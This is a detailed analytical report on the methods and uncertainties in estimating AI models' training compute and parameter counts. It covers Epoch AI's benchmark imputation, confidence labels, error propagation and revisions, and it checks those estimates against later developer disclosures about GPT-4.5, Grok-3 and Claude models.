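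The error for closed models could well be larger. Closed developers often have no models in the reference set, so the version of the test that removed the whole Llama 3 family best matches their situation. The largest model in the table took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimator has to extrapolate the curves for anything bigger. Closed developers may also have better data or methods. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, thought that OpenAI had probably distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, which would raise its scores without adding much to its own training compute. A test on open models can't detect whether closed models as a group get better scores for their compute than open ones.

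A similar method for estimating model size shows how serious this problem can be. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure. A model has to store such facts in its parameters, so the share it gets right is a clue to its size. The scores closely tracked the sizes of 89 open-weight models, and the first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers then reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that Li's code set negative scores at each difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it did not, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not regard as reliable either.

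Li replied with results from several other scoring rules and choices of reference models, which put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Two of the rules explained 91% and 88% of the variation among the open models, yet one gave 7.6 trillion and the other 3.1 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper reports a median error factor of 1.48 on open models and gives ranges for closed ones that run from about a third of the estimate to three times it. Epoch AI's method also depends on choices, such as which benchmarks to include and where to set the efficiency cutoff, and good results on open models don't show that those choices suit closed ones.

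### Where benchmark imputation fails

Imputation becomes less accurate as the reference models age. If the compute needed to reach a given score fell to a third each year, a model released a year after the reference models would appear to have taken three times as much compute as it did. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, gives DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 as examples of newer models that outperform older ones trained with the same compute. For this reason, Epoch AI did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had estimated this way. It said only that the model had probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, given its scores and Google's resources.

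Epoch AI also does not use the method for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models do much more computation while answering a question, which raises their scores without adding to their training compute. Their extra training is also unusually effective. Epoch AI's 2025 article on GPT-5's training compute roughly estimates that developers can use reasoning techniques to get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. A compute estimate based on the scores of ordinary models would then be about nine times too high. Leading developers now use these techniques routinely, which may partly explain why none of the closed 2026 releases in Costa's sample had a compute value.

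Image and video models have no standard tests to fit the curves to. Epoch AI instead compared OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Users preferred the output of the newer models, and their developers had more chips than they needed for a training run of that size. Epoch AI concluded that both had probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP but did not estimate how much more.

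Researchers who study how scores depend on compute should leave out imputed values, as Epoch AI advises, and can do so using the estimation-method field in its database. Imputed values are derived from the relationship being studied, so a model with an imputed value will fall near the existing curve however much compute its developer used. Including such models would make the relationship look tighter than it is. It would also hide progress in efficiency, because the method assumes that the unknown model is about as efficient as the reference models. Any error in the curves also carries over to every value imputed from them.

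### Training cost and chip stock

When a developer reveals what a training run cost, an estimator can divide the cost by the price of a chip-hour and apply the hardware formula. Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, using prices from the French cloud provider Scaleway, and got 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An estimate of compute from training cost depends heavily on the assumed price per chip-hour and utilization. In a comparison of training compute with total research spending, Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilization for pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chips. At those values, $10 million would pay for between 1.8 × 10²⁴ and 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range of almost a factor of five even if the cost is known exactly. Developers often describe the cost only vaguely. Epoch AI converted Anthropic's remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" into a range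 of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer's stock of chips limits how much compute it could have used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that this figure is based on OpenAI's disclosure that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity and on the power needs of the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year.

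Even an accurate chip count sets only a loose limit on one model's training compute. If OpenAI had used all its chips for a single 90-day run at 40% utilization, they would have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. But about half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and if that was still true in 2025, less than a quarter of the total was left for all its final training runs. An estimator can also consider how much compute a company would be willing to commit to one run. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. He estimated at the time that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips, and said that tying up about half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible."

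### Model size from price and speed

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so a larger model is usually slower and more expensive to run. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the minimum time per token on one chip as the size of the parameters in bytes divided by the memory speed. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it could produce at most about 210 tokens a second for one user. Yet one provider served the model at about 400. A provider can go faster by splitting the model across several chips or storing the parameters in fewer bits, and an outsider usually doesn't know whether it has done either.

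In his 2024 article, Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. OpenAI was charging $10 per million output tokens and producing 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with $30 and at most about 55 tokens a second for GPT-4 Turbo. Allowing for a profit margin, he concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters, and said that this "could easily be off by a factor of 2."

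Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, later used response times to estimate the parameter counts of models whose size was known. The average error was about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters when they used the correct value for one of the model's internal dimensions, and about 65% when they had to estimate that value too. Their largest model had 30 billion parameters, and they had not tested the timing estimates across different serving setups. The lack of such tests is a serious limitation for commercial services, because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that speed varies widely among providers of the same model.

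Price alone is a much poorer guide. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti fitted a separate relationship between price and size for each year from 2024 to 2026. Price explained only 45–58% of the variation. They estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 46 trillion parameters, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion. They put GPT-5.2 at 74 trillion and the more expensive GPT-5.4 at only 11 trillion, because the models came out in different calendar years and they used a different fit for each. For the very expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, they got about 145,000 trillion, which they acknowledged was probably wrong.

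How much text a model has memorized may be a better sign of its size. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) tested how accurately models could continue well-known texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The results explained 95% of the variation in size among 19 dense open-weight models. The method also gave correct minimum sizes for all 16 mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić also applied it to 21 closed models, whose developers have not published the sizes needed to check the results. Checks on closed models are rare. Alan D. Thompson, who combines evidence from prices, chip supply and comparisons with open models, reports that his estimates for Grok-3 and Grok-4 matched figures disclosed later. But this is his own account, and both models come from one developer.

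Training compute depends on a model's active parameters and the number of training tokens, so even knowing the model's correct size would not be enough to calculate it. Li found that factual knowledge tracks a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters better than its active ones, and for DeepSeek-V2 the total is 11 times the active count. Price and speed don't isolate the active count either. According to Epoch AI, a mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same total parameters but more expensive than one with the same active parameters. The number of training tokens can matter just as much. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are about the same size, but Meta trained the newer model on far more text and used nearly eight times as much compute.

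## What the stated uncertainty ranges mean

Epoch AI gives nearly every record in its database a confidence label of Confident, Likely or Speculative, because the evidence ranges from developers' own reports to rough guesses. It defines each label by a 90% interval. For nine records in ten, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the recorded value if the label is Confident, 10 if it is Likely, and about 31 if it is Speculative. A shorter summary by Epoch AI rounds the last factor to 30 and omits the 90%, so someone who read only that summary could mistake the ranges for hard limits, although one record in ten should fall outside them.

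### Turning a label into probabilities

A label gives only the two ends of an interval. An analyst has to assume a shape for the error before calculating anything else, such as the chance that a model exceeds a legal threshold. The usual choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the recorded value. This suits training compute, which can't be negative and whose estimation errors multiply. Cottier and colleagues used lognormal distributions for most of the inputs to simulate the uncertainty in training costs.

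In a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the center. For a label with a factor of F, the standard deviation in powers of ten is therefore:

σ = log₁₀(F) / 1.645

For a Confident record, this is 0.477 / 1.645, or 0.29. The table applies the formula to a recorded value of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Label | Factor | σ | 90% interval (FLOP) | Even odds of being within | Chance of being below 10²⁵ |
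|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 0.29 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ | a factor of 1.6 | 1% |
| Likely | 10 | 0.61 | 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ | a factor of 2.6 | 13% |
| Speculative | 31 | 0.91 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ | a factor of 4.1 | 22% |

If a record of this size is rated Confident, there is little doubt that the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but if it is rated Speculative, the chance that the model doesn't exceed the threshold is more than one in five.

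The bell curve fits some records badly. The evidence for GPT-4 is a leak. If the leak is accurate, the recorded value is probably within a few tens of percent of the truth, but if it isn't, the error could be almost any size. A distribution that reflected this would have a tall peak and long tails. A Speculative interval for GPT-4 would also extend up to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. An analyst can safely rule out a value that high because GPT-4 finished training in August 2022.

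### What a label describes

A record can contain figures for compute, parameters and dataset size, but it has only one label, which describes the most uncertain of them. Epoch AI notes that this is typically the compute. But if a developer stated its training compute exactly and described its data only as "trillions" of tokens, the record could get a poor label because of the data. A compute figure should therefore be at least as certain as its label suggests.

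Of the 3,731 records, 3,535 have a confidence label but only 1,429 have a compute figure, so at least 2,106 of the labels must describe something other than compute. The notes in each record are a better guide, because they often show how Epoch AI's staff arrived at the compute figure.

Staff choose the label by judging the evidence under Epoch AI's rules. A record is Confident if the developer reported all three figures or everything needed to calculate them. It can still be Confident if staff had to assume the utilization, since the typical range of 30–50% changes an estimate by much less than a factor of 3. Ambiguous evidence can make a record Likely, as with MedBERT, whose developers didn't report the number format. Speculative records depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for details that the developer hasn't reported, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example. These rules let the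 Confident label cover figures of very different quality. For Llama 2 70B, which has this label, the two calculations of compute differ by only 9%.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an earlier manual, defined the labels by how much the staff had to assume. A Confident estimate needed no significant assumptions, a Likely one needed some, and a Speculative one needed several that could be wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the definitions changed to 90% intervals in June 2024. The changelog doesn't mention any regrading of existing records, so some older labels may still reflect the number of assumptions rather than how far off the estimate could be. The two can differ a lot, because an estimate with several harmless assumptions can be more accurate than one with a single bad assumption.

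The same model can also have different grades on different pages. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses the grades High-precision, Low-precision and Speculative, and GPT-4 is Low-precision. If Low-precision means the same as Likely, the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the same recorded value, the documentation's Speculative label would widen the interval to between 6.8 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

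For a few models, the list also gives a range, which is more informative than the grade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is graded Low-precision, but its range extends about a factor of 3 on either side of the recorded value, as a Confident interval would. Epoch AI thinks training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It records 1.5 × 10²⁶ and grades the figure Speculative. If that grade had its usual meaning in the database, the interval would extend to 4.7 × 10²⁷, more than 20 times the top of Epoch AI's range.

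### Building a range from the inputs

When an estimate comes from the hardware formula, an analyst can calculate its uncertainty from the uncertainty in each input. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

σ² = σ²(chips) + σ²(days) + σ²(utilization)

Each σ is again in powers of ten. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates carbon emissions from training, applies the same rule to percentage errors. Percentages work well for small errors but are awkward here, because a true value can be 200% above an estimate but not 200% below it.

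For example, in an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. These ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so they are 80% intervals, and each end is 1.28 standard deviations from the center. Epoch AI gave no utilization for GPT-4.5, so the calculation below treats Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50% as another 80% interval.

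| Input | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Middle (geometric mean) | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | 0.155 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 | 0.103 |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 39% | 0.087 |

The combined σ is √(0.155² + 0.103² + 0.087²), or 0.205, which gives a 90% interval of a factor of 2.2 either way. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion FLOP/s, so the central estimate is:

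63,000 × 122 × 86,400 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.39 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The interval runs from 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶, which is narrower than a Confident interval, although OpenAI supplied none of the inputs. The number of chips contributes more than half of the variance, so learning the exact utilization would reduce the uncertainty factor only from 2.2 to 2.0. The assumption that the three errors are independent matters more, because the factor would be 3.7 if they always went in the same direction.

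Yet Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the central estimate and well outside the interval. That figure appears to come from benchmark scores. Matching it would require utilization of about 21%, even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run in the table. OpenAI may have used the chips inefficiently or partly for other work, or the benchmark scores may be misleading. Error propagation can't settle this, because it accounts only for the uncertainty the analyst assigned to the inputs. A factor of 10 around 6.4 × 10²⁵ would include both estimates, which supports using wide labels when the evidence is indirect.

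Cottier and colleagues were less certain about chip-hours in general than these GPT-4.5 ranges imply. In their simulation of training costs, they assumed chip-hours were accurate to within a factor of 3. Combining this with the same utilization uncertainty as before gives a factor of about 3.1, just outside the Confident range.

### Ranges for GPT-4o and Sora Turbo

For other OpenAI models in the spending analysis, Epoch AI gave ranges for the compute itself. These also run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and an analyst has to widen them before comparing them with the labels.

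| Model | 10th to 90th percentile (FLOP) | σ | Equivalent 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.27 | a factor of 2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | 0.39 | a factor of 4.4 |
| Sora Turbo | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 0.78 | a factor of 19 |

The range for Sora Turbo has the same endpoints as a Likely interval around 10²⁵, but it covers only 80% of the probability. The matching 90% interval extends a factor of 19 either way, about midway between Likely and Speculative on a logarithmic scale.

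The range for GPT-4o is slightly narrower than a Confident interval, although Epoch AI's list of large models labels its compute figure Low-precision. The middle of the range is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the list records 3.8 × 10²⁵, a value that comes from benchmark scores. On a lognormal curve fitted to the range, the recorded value is at about the 80th percentile, so an analyst who treats a recorded value as the median of Epoch AI's beliefs may be wrong. An expert who answered 2.2 × 10²⁵ would agree with the Epoch AI page that gives the range but miss the list's value by a factor of 1.7.

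For OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch AI estimated only the compute added to the base model, which it put at 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. This range is very wide, but it has little effect on the total. If the base model took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be between 2.2 and 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of the uncertainty would still come from the base model.

### Whether the labels are calibrated

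An analyst could test Epoch AI's labels the way seed questions test an expert's ranges. The analyst would find models whose developers disclosed their compute after Epoch AI had estimated it, take each estimate and label from a dated copy of the database made before the disclosure, and count how often the true value fell inside the interval. The analyst would have to exclude figures that Epoch AI had copied from developers, since they would match automatically, and labels that described the parameters or the dataset size.

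Such a test would need a lot of disclosures. With 20 records, a calibrated label has a 12% chance of no misses, so finding none wouldn't show that the intervals were too wide. That chance falls below 5% only at 29 records. Measuring the size of the errors would take fewer disclosures. If the tester divided each error, in powers of ten, by the label's σ, the results should have a standard deviation of about 1 if the label is calibrated. If Confident estimates were typically off by only 20%, the standard deviation would be closer to 0.3.

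No published test of this kind appears to exist. The nearest substitutes compare one estimation method with another. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* compares operation counts with hardware estimates for a few models and finds that the two differ by at most a factor of 1.7. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues relied on this result in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the study for which they first built the database. To allow for error when fitting trends, they multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, regardless of how good the evidence for it was.

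*How Green Can AI Be?* (2024) describes a larger comparison, covering 106 models in Epoch AI's database. Its authors calculated chip-hours from the number of chips and the training time, then again by dividing the recorded compute by the chip's speed. But where Epoch AI had calculated the compute from the same chips and hours, the two figures would agree even if the inputs were wrong. Any two methods can also share an omission, such as a stage of training that neither counts. Both calculations are possible only for well-documented models, so these comparisons provide almost no evidence about Speculative records.

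Only Cottier and colleagues compared their estimates with reported totals, and they did so for cost, not compute. They found suitable data for only two models. For OPT-175B, they estimated $700,000 from hardware and energy prices, while the developers' log implied $1.98 million. That is 2.8 times as much, but still inside their 90% interval. Their estimate for BLOOM was closer. Two results inside the interval are weak evidence that it is reliable, because intervals that contained the true value only half the time would still contain it in both tests a quarter of the time.

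Many of the labels seem too wide. There are only three, so staff who follow the definitions have to round up. For example, an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 4.4, like the one for GPT-4o mini, has to be labeled Likely, and a Likely interval would contain the true value about 99% of the time. A factor of 3 is also wider than necessary for models on which two methods agree to within 10% or even 50%.

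Some Confident records could still be badly wrong. Estimates of Llama 3.2 1B's training compute based on chip-hours and on token count differ by a factor of 12. Either estimate could be labeled Confident under Epoch AI's rules, but they can't both be within a factor of 3 of the truth. Errors in Confident records may therefore be mostly small, but occasionally very large when an estimator misunderstands what an input covers. There is hardly any evidence about the size of errors in Speculative records, because the developers of those models have published the least.

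## How estimates are revised and what later disclosures show

Most of Epoch AI's figures for closed models are provisional. Epoch AI warns, in label definitions that Our World in Data reproduces, that estimates labeled "Speculative" may change substantially as more information becomes available. A revised figure isn't always more accurate, because Epoch AI may have changed its method or definitions without learning anything new about the model. Developers sometimes make remarks that can be used to check an estimate, but these usually give only a rough cost or an upper limit.

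### Why a recorded value changes

The most obvious reason to revise an estimate is new evidence, such as a leak, satellite images of a data center or a developer's remark about cost. Some estimates are provisional from the start. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it.

Revising one estimate can give reason to revise others that depend on it. Epoch AI estimated Grok-2's compute from xAI's comparisons of the model with GPT-4 and Grok-3, and estimated Grok-3's compute partly from a comparison with Grok-2. It then estimated Grok 4's compute from what it knew about Grok-3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up, and cautioned that xAI's public statements are "often vague." If OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 had taken half as much compute as the leak suggests, Epoch AI would have reason to reconsider its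 estimates for all three xAI models.

Staff can also reach a different total from the same facts by weighing them differently. For Mistral Large 2, they combined evidence about the cluster Mistral may have used, the likely increase in compute over Mistral Large, and the model's MMLU score.

Definitions can change too. In its September 2025 article on GPT-5, Epoch AI left open whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its data. If Epoch AI decided to count it, the totals for many small models would rise sharply.

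An estimate's confidence label also depends on how the labels are defined. Under the definitions that Our World in Data reproduces, an estimate based on a detailed leak can be labeled Likely. Yet Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4, whose inputs come from a leak, as an example of a Speculative record. GPT-4's label could therefore improve even if OpenAI disclosed nothing more about the model.

### How to find a revision

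Epoch AI's public changelog has three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. They describe changes to the documentation and to how the website displays the table. In May 2025, for example, Epoch AI adjusted its formula for the power that a training run draws, to account for models from before modern data centers. None mentions a change to any model's compute figure.

The changelog also omits some changes of definition. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defined a frontier model as one in the top 10 by training compute at its release. A later version of the page limits the term to the top 5. A model that ranked eighth would have lost its frontier status even though its compute figure was the same.

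In the copy of the database that DataHub dates to March 19, 2026, two of the four files have a column for when staff last modified each record. The date applies to the whole record, so staff may have revised the compute figure or only updated the number of citations. The column also doesn't show the old value, so an analyst has to compare dated copies of the database to find out what changed.

The date of a snapshot is easy to get wrong. Our World in Data's page has a "last updated" date of March 12, 2025, but its charts use data retrieved on November 26, 2026. Someone who relied on the first date would think the data was 20 months older than it is.

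Snapshots can also help an analyst find disclosures. If a model moves from Our World in Data's estimated group to its reported group between two snapshots, the developer has probably disclosed the figure in the meantime. The older snapshot would then contain an estimate that Epoch AI made without knowing the developer's figure, and testing the confidence labels requires such estimates.

The 16 largest models in an older copy of Epoch AI's data all appear in a newer list, and every compute figure matches to within 3%, a difference that rounding could explain. The older copy, *Compute-intensive models*, is undated but probably from early 2025, since the newest of its largest models is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on February 24 of that year. The newer one, Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, is from a few months later. The table below shows four of these 16 models, along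 with GPT-4.5.

| Model | Older table (FLOP) | Label | Mid-2025 list (FLOP) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.64 × 10²⁶ | Confident | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | Not among the largest models | None | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.35 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |
| Doubao-pro | 2.505 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | High-precision |
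| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision |

The compute figures barely changed, but the grade for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, went from Speculative to High-precision. In the older table, Epoch AI's staff marked both of its inputs as speculative. They took the parameter count of 500 billion from a post on a Chinese website. To get the token count, they assumed that ByteDance had used about a tenth of a 500-terabyte collection and converted that to 8.35 trillion tokens. The mid-2025 list records only that the estimate comes from parameter count and dataset size, which is usually the most reliable method. An analyst selecting records by grade would have excluded Doubao-pro using the older table and included it using the newer list.

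The notes in the older table also give a 90% interval for GPT-4, from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is narrower than a Confident interval, even though the record is labeled Speculative. The label may reflect the size of the training dataset, which the staff also marked as speculative. The interval is therefore a better guide than the label to the uncertainty in GPT-4's compute.

The matching figures don't show that the estimates were right, because Epoch AI may have received no new evidence about these models in only a few months.

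### Grok-3

xAI released Grok-3 on February 17, 2025, and Epoch AI's figure was the same in both versions from that year. Its staff used the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and two statements by xAI. The company said that Grok-2 had taken more compute than GPT-4, and that Grok-3 had taken around 15 times as much as Grok-2. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Grok-3 must have taken at least about 3.2 × 10²⁶.

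The recorded value of 4.64 × 10²⁶ is well above that minimum. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would need about 136 days to perform that many operations, which is plausible for a large run. The value is also about 16 times the one for Grok-2. This agrees with xAI's comparison but is little evidence for the estimate, because Epoch AI used that comparison to estimate both models.

Epoch AI's later work on Grok 4 raises some doubt about the figures for both Grok-3 and Grok 4. It estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. To produce about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. At 40%, they would have produced 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than the recorded value for Grok-3. xAI may have been unusually efficient or used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of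 the run. The discrepancy is well within a factor of 3, so a Confident label could still be right, but it is large enough to change the answer to a question about which model took more compute.

### Two estimates for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's hardware figures for GPT-4.5 imply about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ in its mid-2025 list, which apparently comes from benchmark scores. The hardware figures are from the analysis of OpenAI's spending, in which Epoch AI gave ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run but did not convert them into FLOP. It thought the run had probably started in May 2024 and ended in September. With the lowest values and 30% utilization, the hardware formula gives:

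40,000 × 90 × 86,400 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With the highest values and 50% utilization, it gives:

100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This range is too wide because all three inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest values together. Epoch AI gave a 10% chance each to a cluster smaller than 40,000 chips and a run shorter than 90 days. If the chance of utilization below 30% was also 10% and the three were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Multiplying the extremes turns three 80% ranges into one that covers about 97% of the probability. The proper 80% range is about 1.4 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be narrower still if OpenAI had been aiming for a particular amount of compute, because a larger cluster would then have meant a shorter run.

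Benchmark imputation could explain the gap between the two estimates. A fourfold error would be large but still within the 90% interval from Epoch AI's own test of the method. GPT-4.5 is also probably bigger than any model in that test.

Benchmark scores also depend on what a developer does after pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models. This separates the two stages because it measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares these losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

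| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Someone judging by scores alone would miss how much pretraining had improved the model. One would expect a lower loss from a much larger pretraining run, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI used more compute, since better data or methods can also reduce loss.

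Epoch AI's other comments also favor the higher estimate. In the spending analysis, it said it had more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its compute in FLOP. In September 2025 it expected that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, whose cost it put at around $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, $500 million would buy 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while 6.4 × 10²⁵ would cost only about $90 million. The same article used $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which would still buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The mid-2025 list describes GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 as "next-generation" models of comparable scale, although its figure for GPT-4.5 is a seventh of the one for Grok-3.

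The true value is therefore probably above 10²⁶ FLOP. But the hardware estimate still depends on outside guesses about how many chips OpenAI used and for how long, so it doesn't prove the lower figure wrong.

### Developers' remarks about earlier models

After Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic corrected him, saying that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) quoted the correction on March 2. Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from this cost, but Anthropic had ruled out the top of that range. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, the recorded value of 3.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $47 million, which fits Anthropic's remark.

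The remark can't confirm Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI used it to make the estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides a slightly better check. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate that model's training compute at 3.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had cost "a few $10M's to train," nearly the same description as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score-based estimate is well inside the range Epoch AI derived from that description, but the range spans a factor of nine, so a badly wrong estimate could also fall inside it.

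Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so estimators have no reason to disagree about whether to count a larger model's compute toward the total.

Loss figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 support treating Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as similar in scale. According to 机器之心, both models had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 on Anthropic's index, up from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That increase is about as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute from its scores, it might have mistaken better post-training for more compute.

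OpenAI's loss figures support another of Epoch AI's assumptions. When Epoch AI estimated the compute behind OpenAI's reasoning models, it assumed that OpenAI had built them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, which fits that assumption, although two separately trained models could have the same loss. Neither company's loss figures show how much compute any of the models took.

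### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. According to backslashN's post on LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

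Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an article on the same day as McCandlish's post, and the two are easy to confuse. backslashN attributed the compute figure to Kaplan's article, while Vladimir Nesov's reply linked to McCandlish's post. Kaplan wrote mainly about whether AI companies should use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down. He also predicted that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish's statement is the one to compare with outside estimates, because it described models that Anthropic had already released.

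McCandlish used the disclosure to argue that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some highly capable models, according to another Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic had recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. He acknowledged that revealing the figure would hurt Anthropic competitively, and said that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its training was efficient, but a false statement would have been risky because the company was asking regulators to examine more of its own models.

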